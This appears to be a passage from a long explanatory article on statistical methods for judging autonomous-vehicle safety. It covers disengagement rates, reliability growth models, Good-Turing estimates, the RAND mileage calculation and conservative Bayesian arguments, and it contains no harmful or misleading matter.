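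Even slight dependence between sensors' errors can greatly reduce how many errors each sensor may make. Berk and colleagues consider a hypothetical system that accepts an object when at least two of three sensors report it, and that may accept a false object only once in a billion hours. If the errors are independent, each sensor can make about 1.5 errors per 1,000 hours. If another sensor makes the same error 1 percent of the time, each can make only about one error in 30 million hours, by the paper's formula. An analyst would need hundreds of known errors to measure a coincidence rate of 1 percent with any confidence.

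Researchers have tried the method on real recordings. Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021), in *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, compared its estimates for five sensors with a reference built from high-resolution lidar and human labels. The estimates were of the right order of magnitude but did not match the reference exactly. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, applied the method to object data derived from a Waymo dataset. Their estimates were close to the sensors' actual error rates but were not robust to changes in the method's parameters. This is a serious weakness, because an analyst without a reference truth could not tell which settings gave the right answer.

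The method is also better suited to objects than to unsafe states. Sensors detect objects constantly, so a short drive produces plenty of data, but five unsafe states in a million miles are too few to fill eight combinations. Many unsafe states also don't involve a sensor error. Khan and colleagues attributed only 17 percent of disengagements with a known cause to perception. If the vehicle detects a cyclist correctly but misjudges where the cyclist is going, the sensor outputs will match, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

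### Estimating hazards of a kind not yet seen

Some hazards are missing from a company's records because its vehicles have not met them yet. The Good-Turing formula, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates the probability that the next event will be of a new type:

P(new type) ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of events recorded and f₁ is the number of types that have occurred exactly once. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) analyzes the error of this estimator.

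If a company has confirmed 200 unsafe states and sorted them by type, and 12 types have occurred only once, the next unsafe state has about a 6 percent chance of being a new type. This estimate comes from setting aside each of the 200 events in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 199. For 12 of the 200, or 6 percent, it does not. At five unsafe states per million miles, the company should expect about 0.3 new types per million miles.

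The formula assumes that events arrive at random from a stable mix of situations. Ordinary road testing fits this assumption better than testing selected scenarios does. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, compare driving for miles to testing software with random inputs, and testing selected scenarios to picking inputs from each of several categories. They warn that even covering every category leaves the residual risk unknown. But road tests don't fully meet the assumption either. If a fleet passes the same odd construction site every day, one rare hazard can appear ten times. It then no longer counts as a type seen once, so the estimate falls even though the tests have revealed little about other roads.

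The estimate also depends on how finely the company sorts its events. If a mattress, a ladder and a sofa each appeared in the road once, they count as three types. If an engineer groups them as "debris", f₁ drops from 12 to 9 and the estimate drops from 6 to 4.5 percent. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a related problem in scenario testing, where engineers must divide continuous quantities such as speed into arbitrary categories.

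Software researchers have used Good-Turing estimates in fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to find faults. The estimate gives the probability that the next input will trigger behavior they have not seen, which helps them decide whether to keep testing. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the formula to machine-learning systems in sensing devices. It counts both situations that have never occurred and those that have occurred too few times for the system to be reliable. The paper says that researchers have seldom explicitly connected such estimates to the risk of deploying machine learning. Published applications to hazards that automated vehicles encounter are hard to find, although a company with a well-sorted list of confirmed unsafe states could do the calculation in minutes.

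The formula gives the combined probability of all new types, but not how many there are or how much harm they would do. It also covers only hazards that the driver or the software can recognize. Any other kind never gets onto the list, even if the vehicle encounters it every week.

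## Does a low or falling takeover rate mean a safer vehicle?

Planting faults, reviewing recordings and comparing detectors all require access to a company's vehicles or data. Regulators, journalists and investors usually have only the published takeover rate. They can't tell which takeovers were necessary, but they can follow the rate from year to year and compare it between companies. Even if many takeovers were needless, the rate would be useful if it fell whenever vehicles became safer, or if companies with low rates later had fewer crashes.

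### How reliability growth models work

A software reliability growth model forecasts a program's future failures from its past ones. It assumes that faults in the program cause failures at random during use and that engineers fix a fault once a failure reveals it, so failures become rarer as testing continues. To apply the model to road tests, analysts treat each disengagement as a failure and often measure testing in miles driven.

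The Musa-Okumoto model, published in 1984, assumes that each failure lowers the failure rate by the same percentage:

λ = λ₀e^(−θμ)

Here λ₀ is the failure rate at the start, μ is the expected number of failures so far, and θ controls how much each one lowers the rate. Since λ is also the speed at which μ grows with the miles driven, τ, solving the equation gives

μ(τ) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θτ).

Suppose a vehicle starts with one takeover per 1,000 miles, and each takeover leads to a fix that lowers the rate by about 1 percent (θ = 0.01):

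| Miles driven | Expected takeovers so far | Miles per takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 69 | 2,000 |
| 1 million | 240 | 11,000 |
| 10 million | 462 | 101,000 |

The first improvements come quickly. Later, making takeovers ten times rarer requires about ten times as much driving.

The S-shaped Gompertz model instead assumes that testers find few failures at first, then more as they learn where to look, and then fewer as the faults run out.

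### Forecasts of takeovers

Merkel (2018), in *Software Reliability Growth Models Predict Autonomous Vehicle Disengagement Events*, fitted the Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz models to the California filings of Waymo, which had driven more than 1.4 million miles, and Cruise, which had driven about 141,000. The Musa-Okumoto curve had a typical error of about 2.5 disengagements for each company, while the Gompertz curve had a typical error of 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. Merkel then fitted both models to the first two-thirds of the monthly figures and compared their forecasts with the rest. The Gompertz model produced no plausible fit. The Musa-Okumoto forecasts were roughly right, though too low for Waymo and too high for Cruise, with wide margins of error.

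These fits look better than they are because Merkel used running totals. A running total never falls, and each month's figure includes all the earlier months, so a smooth curve usually passes close to it.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied eight models to 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, they used the models to predict the median distance to the next one. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. The researchers corrected each model using its own past errors, which brought the forecasts much closer together, and arrived at a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If disengagements occur at random at a constant rate, the average distance is 1.44 times the median, or roughly 10,000 to 11,500 miles. This agrees with the 11,000 miles per disengagement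 that Waymo was publicizing around that time.

In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) studied four companies from December 2017 to November 2019. They had the date of each disengagement, whereas Zhao and colleagues had only monthly totals and had to place the events at random within each month.

| Company | Disengagements | Test miles | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Estimated trend |
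|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 | From about 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 | From about 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 | From about 10 to 0.1 |
| Zoox | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 | Constant at about 0.6 |

Pony AI's large improvement deserves little weight, because all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two vehicles that drove very few miles. No formula was best for every company. Among the standard ones, the Gompertz model fitted Waymo's data slightly better than the others, although Merkel had found it much worse than Musa-Okumoto. Hong and colleagues fitted their models to the full two years of data and kept none back to test a forecast.

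The latest California figures allow a rough test of these models. Waymo's Gompertz curve, extended to the year ending in November 2025, predicts about two disengagements in the 3.3 million miles that Waymo drove, but Waymo reported 174. Zoox's constant rate predicts about 720 in 1.2 million miles, but Zoox reported 20. Hong and colleagues never proposed forecasting six years ahead, and a lot changed at both companies in the meantime. Still, one forecast was too low by a factor of about 100 and the other too high by a factor of 36, so a model that fits two years of data well can predict later years badly.

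Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, sorted the disengagements of Waymo's test vehicles in San Francisco by cause and found different trends, which a single rate for all causes would have hidden. In one group of vehicles, disengagements that Waymo attributed to software discrepancies became more frequent at first, then fell sharply after about six months. The researchers' standard formula could not describe a rate that rises and then falls, so they concluded that they could not use it for forecasting. Disengagements attributed to perception did not improve. Their daily rate leveled off after about 100 days, and their rate per mile rose at higher mileages, especially beyond 18,000 miles.

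None of these four studies tested whether a forecast of takeovers also predicts crashes. Merkel calls it "at least plausible" that disengagements track the crashes that would happen without a safety driver, but leaves the relationship to further research. In Waymo's tests through 2017, which Merkel discusses, the supervised crash rate per mile stayed flat while disengagements became much rarer. Merkel points out that safety drivers probably prevented many crashes, and that other motorists contributed to some of those that occurred. In the sum c + hpt, fewer takeovers mean less residual risk only if hp, the share that prevented a crash, does not rise enough to offset the decline.

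### Why the rate can fall without a safer vehicle

In their 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues call it wrong to treat disengagements per mile as a safety indicator. They argue that the driving software, the safety driver's ability to supervise it, and the safety subsystems change together. A safety subsystem is a simpler backup, such as one that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. When the driving software improves, the driver may pay less attention or trust it more, as the experiments on rare hazards and on trust in automation suggest. The backup can also become less effective, even if nobody alters it, because the software now fails in different ways.

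Suppose the driving software gets into 10 unsafe states per million miles. Eight begin with a failed sensor, and the backup catches 90 percent of those. The other two begin with a wrong prediction about another road user, and the backup catches only 10 percent of those. In total, it catches 7.4 and misses 2.6. Engineers then fix most of the sensor failures, leaving two. The backup now catches two of the four remaining unsafe states and misses the other two. Takeovers that the backup started have fallen by 73 percent, but the unsafe states it misses have fallen by only 23 percent.

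Changes in routes and drivers can have an even larger effect. Suppose a company tests one vehicle downtown and in the suburbs, splitting its miles equally. Per million miles, the vehicle gets into 20 unsafe states downtown and 2 in the suburbs. The safety driver catches 90 percent of them and also makes 300 needless takeovers per million miles downtown and 40 in the suburbs. The table compares three ways in which the takeover rate could fall by about half the next year:

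- The company moves most of its testing to the suburbs, so only 20 percent of the miles are downtown.
- The driver comes to trust the vehicle, makes half as many needless takeovers and catches only 70 percent of unsafe states.
- The vehicle improves, which halves both its unsafe states and the odd behavior that prompts needless takeovers.

| Per million miles | First year | Easier routes | More trusting driver | Better vehicle |
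|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 180 | 97 | 93 | 90 |
| Unsafe states | 11 | 5.6 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Missed unsafe states | 1.1 | 0.56 | 3.3 | 0.55 |
| Unsafe states on downtown roads alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

An outsider who sees only the first row can't tell these cases apart. The tests have become three times as dangerous in the case of the more trusting driver. They are safer in the case of the easier routes, but the vehicle is as dangerous downtown as before, which would matter if the company opened its service there.

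Route changes this large do happen. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a study of one automated fleet in San Francisco. During early testing, the fleet drove in areas where the usual crash rate was below the county average. After the commercial launch, it drove more in dense areas, and the usual crash rate for its mix of roads was over 30 percent above the average. An unchanged vehicle would probably have needed more takeovers after such a move. Analysts could correct for this by calculating a separate takeover rate for each road type, but California's filings didn't break down the miles that way.

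A downward trend also doesn't mean that every software update is an improvement, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and people on the road are exposed to the newest version. A growth model forecasts that version's failures from the record of older versions, and the forecast won't change until new failures occur.

Needless takeovers make the problem worse. In the earlier example of 100 takeovers per million miles, five of them necessary, an update that doubled the number of unsafe states would raise the count to about 105. Counts near 100 commonly vary by about 10 by chance. An analyst would need about 64 million miles with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

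Zhao and colleagues say that extrapolation could support a safety claim if a company could show that every update reduces hazardous failures. They suggest that limiting how the software learns and running extensive simulations before each release might help. They concede, however, that a sound argument of this kind does not yet exist and may be infeasible.

### What a ranking rewards

Comparisons between companies have all these problems and also give companies a reason to change their drivers' behavior. Philip Koopman, Osyk's co-author, argues that ranking companies by disengagements rewards late takeovers. A company that tells its drivers to act at the first sign of trouble looks worse than one that tells them to wait. In his hypothetical example, a test vehicle is about to run a red light late at night. The driver sees no cross traffic and lets it run the light, because a takeover would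 worsen the company's figures.

The ranking also penalizes companies for testing in hard conditions. If a company starts testing in rain, or trains its drivers to intervene sooner, its rate will probably get worse, though both changes may be signs of a good program. The more trusting driver in the table would move the company up the ranking, even though that driver's tests are three times as dangerous as before.

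Merkel, who is much more optimistic about the rate, also warns that if regulators made self-reported disengagements a condition of approval, companies might be tempted to modify their software and tell drivers not to disengage in marginal situations.

Evidence that companies have told test drivers to avoid taking over is hard to find. Drivers are commonly told to disengage whenever they are in doubt, even though ranking companies by takeover rate rewards fewer takeovers. Because companies decide for themselves which takeovers to report, the pressure to rank well may affect the reports more than the driving. The test they use to decide also matters. If a company reports only takeovers that prevented a collision in simulation, it will leave out a case in which the vehicle would have missed a pedestrian by an inch.

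### Finding faults and planning tests

The best reason to count takeovers is that they help engineers. Many takeovers are near misses, and Zhao and colleagues call studying near misses a powerful way to find flaws before they cause accidents. Merkel suggests that simulation may amplify road testing, since many situations worth simulating come from disengagements. For finding flaws, a description of what went wrong is more useful than the takeover rate.

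The rate itself can help a company plan. Rearranging the Musa-Okumoto model gives the total distance needed to reach a target rate λ:

τ = (1/λ − 1/λ₀) / θ

In the example with θ = 0.01, reaching one takeover per 50,000 miles would take about 4.9 million miles. A company that has driven one million can budget for another 3.9 million and revise the plan if takeovers don't decline as expected. An error in this forecast would waste money and time, but the same error in a safety decision could endanger people. Zhao and colleagues would also allow a forecast as a starting belief in a conservative Bayesian analysis, if analysts first remove the needless takeovers and account for the missed dangers.

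A low enough takeover rate could even prove something about safety. In the sum hu = c + hpt, neither h nor p can exceed 1, so

hu ≤ c + t.

The crash rate of the vehicle driving alone can be no higher than the supervised vehicle's crash rate plus its takeover rate. This limit assumes the worst case, that every takeover prevented a crash, so it requires no simulation or estimate of the miss rate. But takeovers are still far too common for the limit to show that a vehicle is safer than human drivers. Zoox's rate, the lowest of the three in the latest California comparison, is about 16 disengagements per million miles, while human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have about four police-reported crashes per million miles. The limit also fails if a company leaves out takeovers that it wrongly considers harmless.

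Jäger and colleagues applied this worst case to Waymo's driverless vehicles in San Francisco. Over 1.24 million miles, the vehicles had 14 disengagements and 21 crashes, five of which the researchers judged to be the vehicle's fault. Counting all 14 disengagements as crashes brings the total to 19, or about 15 per million miles. Assuming that human ride-hailing drivers in the city were mainly responsible for half of their crashes, they caused about 32 per million miles. This figure is much higher than four because it includes minor crashes that nobody reported to the police. The result supports the paper's claim that Waymo's vehicles were at least as reliable as these drivers, but it depends on the researchers' own judgments of fault.

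### Waymo and Cruise without safety drivers

The strongest test of the takeover rate is what happened after companies removed their safety drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined crash reports that companies filed with the US government from July 2021 to December 2024. Many described trivial contacts. The researchers read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, counting doubtful cases as reportable. They classed 159 of 736 crashes as reportable, and 105 of those involved Waymo or Cruise vehicles with no human driver aboard.

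| | Waymo | Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per disengagement, December 2017 to November 2019 | 12,100 | 8,300 |
| Estimated miles per disengagement at the end of that period | About 20,000 | About 20,000 |
| Reportable driverless crashes, July 2021 to December 2024 | 64 | 41 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | No usable figure |
| Reportable driverless crashes per million miles | 1.28 | Unknown |

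Waymo's crash rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68 percent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent). Its rate of crashes that injured someone was 81 percent lower, but almost half of the Waymo vehicles in reportable crashes had nobody inside to be hurt.

Among the three cities with substantial mileage, the advantage was smallest in San Francisco, at 35 percent. That figure may be too low, because Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (2023) that some California police agencies report only some or none of their property-damage crashes to the state database, which makes human drivers there look safer than they are. Both papers by Scanlon and colleagues come from Waymo employees, who have an interest in the result. Teoh and colleagues reached their result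 independently, though they relied on Waymo for its mileage.

Waymo's takeover rate barely reflected this record. In the latest California data, its test vehicles had one disengagement every 19,234 miles, almost the same as the estimate for November 2019, six years earlier. Yet between 2020 and 2024, its annual driverless mileage grew from 74,000 in Phoenix to more than 39 million across its cities, with a low crash rate. The takeover rate probably stayed flat partly because the test figures exclude commercial service, where the driving is most dependable.

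Cruise had about the same takeover rate as Waymo by late 2019 and reported an even better one, 28,520 miles per disengagement, for 2020. If equal takeover rates meant equal driverless crash rates, Cruise would have crashed at Waymo's rate of 1.56 per million miles, and its 32 reportable driverless crashes in San Francisco would imply about 20 million driverless miles there. Waymo drove only about 16 million driverless miles in the city through 2024, most of them after Cruise had stopped driverless operation in October 2023. Cruise is therefore very unlikely to have driven 20 million, and its crash rate was probably higher than Waymo's. Without Cruise's mileage, we can't calculate how much higher from these data.

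The severity of the reported crashes also differed. Teoh and colleagues judged 37 percent of Cruise's driverless crashes to be reportable, compared with 17 percent of Waymo's. Cruise's crashes may have been more serious, or Waymo may have reported more of its trivial contacts.

Takeover counts also leave out what the software would have done if the driver had not intervened. In October 2023, another vehicle struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. If a safety driver had been in the car, they would almost certainly have taken over at the first impact, and the log would have recorded one disengagement. Engineers would have seen what the software would do next only if they had continued the simulation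 past the collision.

### Too few companies to test the claim

Tesla could provide an unusually direct test of how many crashes monitors prevent, because it operated robotaxis both with and without a monitor on board in 2025 and 2026. If the roads and software were the same, the difference between the two crash rates would show the monitors' effect. But separate mileage figures for the two kinds of operation are hard to find, and the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied all happened before 2025. Tesla has also reported no autonomous test miles in California since 2019, so it has no recent takeover rate there to compare with its crashes.

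Even with full disclosure, it would take time to get an answer. Suppose the true rates were two reportable crashes per million miles with a monitor and four without. Tesla would need to drive about 12 million miles with monitors and another 12 million without them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference. If it used monitors mainly in new areas, or removed them first on the easiest routes, the comparison would also need to account for differences between the roads.

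Scanlon and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that only one company had enough public data for a rigorous statistical analysis of driverless safety. Teoh and colleagues likewise had to limit their comparison with human drivers to Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage data. The federal government requires companies to report crashes but not the miles driven, which are needed to calculate crash rates.

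Data from one company can't show whether a low takeover rate predicts a low crash rate. If several companies are ranked by takeover rate and again by crash rate, the chance that the two rankings match completely by luck is 50 percent with two companies, one in six with three, and one in 24 with four. Four is therefore the smallest number that could pass the usual 5 percent test, and the result would fail if even one pair were in the wrong order.

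Waymo's record is also too short to show whether its vehicles have fewer fatal crashes or fewer crashes with cyclists than human drivers do. It had no fatal crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, but human drivers would have been involved in only about 1.1 over that distance, so a fleet with the human rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo's three reportable crashes with cyclists amount to 1.19 times the human rate, but the confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be far below the human rate or far above it.

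Adding more companies to the comparison would help only if they were not all alike. A company usually removes its safety drivers once it decides that its vehicles are good enough, and it may base that decision partly on the takeover rate. Companies with poor rates may never operate without drivers, so they would have no driverless crashes to count. Comparisons would then cover only companies with fairly low rates, where differences in instructions, routes and reporting are most likely to outweigh differences between the vehicles.

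## How many miles of testing would support a safety claim?

An analyst can avoid interpreting takeovers by counting only the harm a vehicle does. If it drives far enough without killing anybody, its fatality rate is probably low, however many takeovers it had. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a well-known calculation of the distance required, and other researchers have since looked for ways to shorten that distance.

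### The 275-million-mile calculation

Crashes in the United States killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock used this rate as the benchmark for human driving and asked how far an autonomous vehicle would have to drive without a fatality to show that its rate is no higher.

Their calculation rearranges the rule of three to give the distance for any confidence level C. If F is the probability of a fatality in any one mile, the number of clean miles needed is

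n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F).

Showing with 95 percent confidence that autonomous vehicles have a fatality rate no higher than that of human drivers would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. All the companies testing in California, at their recent pace of about 9 million miles a year, would need about 30 years.

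The number of test miles needed depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent confidence for components. That level would require 64 million miles, while 99 percent would require 422 million. By the same formula, Waymo's roughly 50 million driverless miles without a fatal crash through 2024 give 42 percent confidence that its fatality rate is below the 2013 national average.

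A safe vehicle can easily fail this test, which requires 275 million miles without a fatality. A vehicle as dangerous as human drivers would average three fatalities over that distance and would have none only 5 percent of the time. A vehicle twice as safe would pass 22 percent of the time, and one ten times as safe would pass 74 percent of the time.

### Showing an improvement on human drivers

Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for vehicles that do have fatalities, and for more common kinds of harm:

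| What the test must show, with 95 percent confidence | Fatalities (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no events occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

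Measuring a rate to within 20 percent requires about (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, events. The last row comes from

n = λ[(1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ)]²,

where H is the human rate and λ the vehicle's true rate. The 1.645 provides the 95 percent confidence, and the 0.842 provides an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. Without the 0.842 the distance falls to 5 billion miles, but the test would then miss a real improvement half the time. If the vehicle were only 5 percent safer than human drivers, the distance would be 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the fleet of 100.

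The two longer tests of the fatality rate would each involve nearly 100 deaths. Derek Jones, a software engineer, objected in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that a fleet of 100 is arbitrary, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but as Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London replied, Kalra and Paddock were asking how to decide whether to allow mass operation. A fleet of 100,000 could show whether that decision was right only after the public had been exposed to the risk.

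Large improvements in common events take far fewer miles to detect. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68 percent fewer reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. A test would need only about 2.3 million miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage that large, according to an exact calculation for rare events. Kalra and Paddock expected such comparisons to be conclusive only for crash rates.

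### Earlier results from aviation

Two 1993 papers reached similar conclusions about software in general. The standard example is civil aviation, where regulators want a catastrophic failure probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating that would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

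Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no statistical method can measure reliability at this level with a practical amount of testing. They found that this was true even with reliability growth models, and also for fault-tolerant software, which combines separately written versions of a program in the hope that they won't fail together.

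Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that test flights should hardly change an assessor's mind, because the flying before certification is so short. An aircraft 100 times more dangerous than the requirement allows would still have a 99.9 percent chance of completing 10,000 test hours without a catastrophic failure. Confidence therefore has to come almost entirely from other evidence, which they argued was too weak for the claims people based on it.

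According to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022), Western aviation regulators ask only for proof that software developers followed good practice, not for a statistical demonstration that the software is free of dangerous design faults. Britain's nuclear regulator also asks for independent checks, including statistical testing, but the systems it assesses usually have less extreme safety targets because each is one of several layers of protection.

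### What a supervised mile is worth

The RAND distances are for vehicles driving alone. Kalra and Paddock mention that developers almost always test with a trained operator ready to take control, but their formula has no term for the operator. A clean supervised record describes the vehicle and driver together, so the distance grows to 275 million / (1 − s), where 1 − s is the driver's miss rate:

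| Unsafe states the driver catches | Value of a supervised mile, in driverless miles | Supervised miles needed without a fatality |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.5 | 550 million |
| 84 percent | 0.16 | 1.7 billion |
| 95 percent | 0.05 | 5.5 billion |
| 99 percent | 0.01 | 27.5 billion |

The 84 percent figure is the earlier estimate for Waymo's safety drivers in 2019 and covers contacts of every severity. The table also assumes that drivers are as likely to catch a deadly situation as a mild one. If they catch deadly ones more often, a supervised mile provides even less evidence about deaths.

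If a company simulates what would have happened without each takeover and finds that none prevented a death, its supervised miles count as much as driverless miles, provided the simulator is right. In its 6.1 million supervised miles from 2019, Waymo had no actual or simulated contact in which it expected a severe injury. It would need to repeat that result about 45 times to reach 275 million miles. A vehicle as deadly as human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so the test could miss that risk entirely if the simulator wrongly scored just three takeovers as harmless.

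### Starting from a partial belief

The RAND formula uses only miles as evidence. A company usually knows more when testing starts, because it has simulated the vehicle, inspected its design and verified some of its parts. Bayesian inference can combine this knowledge with the test record. The assessor assigns a probability to every possible fatality rate before the test (the prior distribution), then reweights each rate x by (1 − x)ⁿ, the chance of driving n miles without a fatality if x is the true rate. The result is the posterior distribution.

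However, nobody can justify a complete prior distribution for a new vehicle, and when the test produces few or no fatalities, the shape of the prior strongly affects the answer. The popular uniform prior treats every fatality probability from 0 to 1 per mile as equally likely, which is unrealistic for a car. Zhao and colleagues found in 2020 that, for a test with no fatalities, this prior gives a required distance within one mile of the RAND formula's.

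Their alternative, conservative Bayesian inference, requires much less of the assessor:

1. The assessor states a partial belief, that with probability θ the fatality rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The assessor also gives a lowest possible rate, since tires and engines can fail even if the software is perfect.
2. Infinitely many prior distributions fit this belief. The mathematics finds the one that gives the least support to the claim being tested, that the true rate is at most p.
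3. The assessor updates that distribution with the test record. The resulting confidence in the claim is the minimum that the belief and the record justify.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the least favorable distribution puts all the probability on just two rates, θ on one that meets the goal and 1 − θ on one that doesn't. If the test has no fatalities and p is higher than ε, these rates are ε and a value only just above p. The reasoning goes as follows. Among vehicles that meet the goal, one exactly at ε gains least from a clean record, because it is the most likely of them to have had a fatality. Among those that violate the claim, one just above p is the likeliest to get through the test. Any probability between ε and p would support the claim, so the worst case puts none there. The confidence is therefore at least

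θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For small rates, the distance needed to reach confidence c is approximately

n = {ln[c / (1 − c)] − ln[θ / (1 − θ)]} / (p − ε).

Suppose the claim is that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers (p = 1.09 per 100 million miles) and the goal is to be 100 times safer. An assessor who is 90 percent sure that the vehicle meets the goal has

n = (ln 19 − ln 9) / 0.0000000108 = 69 million miles.

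An assessor with a prior belief of only 10 percent needs 476 million miles. The method requires about the same distance as RAND's when the prior belief is about 49 percent. An assessor with a prior belief of 95 percent needs no miles, because they already have the confidence that the test was supposed to provide.

One fatality changes these distances dramatically. The figures in the last column follow from the same theorem, with a lowest possible rate of one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles, the value that Zhao and colleagues use:

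| Method | Miles needed, no fatality | Miles needed, one fatality |
|---|---|---|
| Classical, as in the RAND calculation | 275 million | 435 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90 percent prior belief | 69 million | 1.6 billion |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10 percent prior belief | 476 million | 2.0 billion |

After a fatality, the least favorable distribution places the safe vehicle at the lowest possible rate instead of at ε. A vehicle that safe would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the vehicle being tested is not that safe. The result therefore depends on the lowest possible rate, for which the assessor has little evidence. Raising that rate a thousandfold, to one in 10¹² miles, would reduce the 1.6 billion miles to about 900 million.

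The prior belief is harder to defend. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. They also suggest pairing the driving software with a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. But automated vehicles have no long history of similar systems, and Bishop and colleagues point out that a simple monitor can have trouble detecting or resolving dangerous traffic situations. The figure of 69 million miles only illustrates the method, since nobody has shown that 90 percent is justified for a real vehicle.

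An assumption that is conservative for one question may not be conservative for another. Zhao and colleagues show that the least favorable distribution for the claim "the rate is below p" leads to overoptimistic estimates of the expected fatality rate.

Safety drivers weaken this method as much as they weaken the RAND calculation. With a driver who catches 95 percent of unsafe states, the required mileage rises from 69 million to about 1.4 billion. If the assessor cannot rule out a driver who catches everything, the least favorable case is a dangerous vehicle with a perfect driver. A record without crashes is then no evidence that the vehicle isn't dangerous. The assessor's confidence stays at 90 percent regardless of mileage, and only the takeovers could raise it.

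### Letting safe operation justify more operation

Bishop and colleagues ask whether a fleet will probably get through its next stretch of driving without a mishap, which is a more modest question than what the lifetime fatality rate is. A mishap can be any event the assessor wants to avoid, such as a serious accident caused by the driving system. If a mishap is unlikely, the fleet drives that stretch, and if none occurs, the additional clean record justifies a longer one. Bishop and colleagues call this bootstrapping confidence.

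In the simplest version, the assessor states a probability P that the system has no fault that could ever cause a mishap. The remaining probability, 1 − P, covers faulty systems with unknown mishap rates, and the method again assumes the worst case. If y is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the driving so far, and the next stretch is k times as long, the probability of a mishap in that stretch is

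(1 − P) y (1 − yᵏ) / [P + (1 − P) y].

The worst case is the value of y that makes this probability largest. A system with a very high mishap rate would probably have had a mishap already, and one with a very low rate will probably not have one soon, so the worst rate is somewhere between. With P = 0.92 and k = 5, the worst rate is one that would have given the system about a 70 percent chance of driving this far without a mishap. The probability of a mishap in the next five times as much driving is then 4.8 percent. An assessor who begins 92 percent sure that the system has no dangerous faults can therefore be 95 percent confident that the fleet will have no mishaps over a further distance five times what it has already driven.

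Bishop and colleagues give the prior belief needed for 95 percent confidence:

| Next stretch, relative to driving so far | Prior belief needed |
|---|---|
| One-fifth as long | 50 percent |
| Equally long | 82 percent |
| 5 times as long | 92 percent |
| 100 times as long | 95 percent |

A growing fleet uses up the permitted distance sooner. If vehicles join at a constant rate, the total distance grows with the square of time, and the distance permitted by k = 5 lasts only √6 − 1, or 1.45, times as long as the fleet has already been driving. After five years, that is about 7.2 more years. If vehicles then began joining at four times the rate, it would be 4.5 years.

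For an early road test, Bishop and colleagues assume an 80 percent prior belief that the system is safe and require only 90 percent confidence in each step, which gives k = 3. One vehicle drives for a month, then three vehicles drive for a month, then nine. After those 13 vehicle-months, the nine may continue for another 4.3 months. The 10 percent risk limit applies to each step separately, so over many steps the total risk could approach 20 percent, the assessor's initial doubt that the system was safe.

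The example treats a very low accident rate as if it were zero, which is reasonable only for short tests. No vehicle on public roads will avoid mishaps forever, and in this model a single mishap proves that the system has a dangerous fault and removes all the accumulated confidence. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for early operation on public roads, or for the whole life of simpler vehicles in places such as mines and factories.

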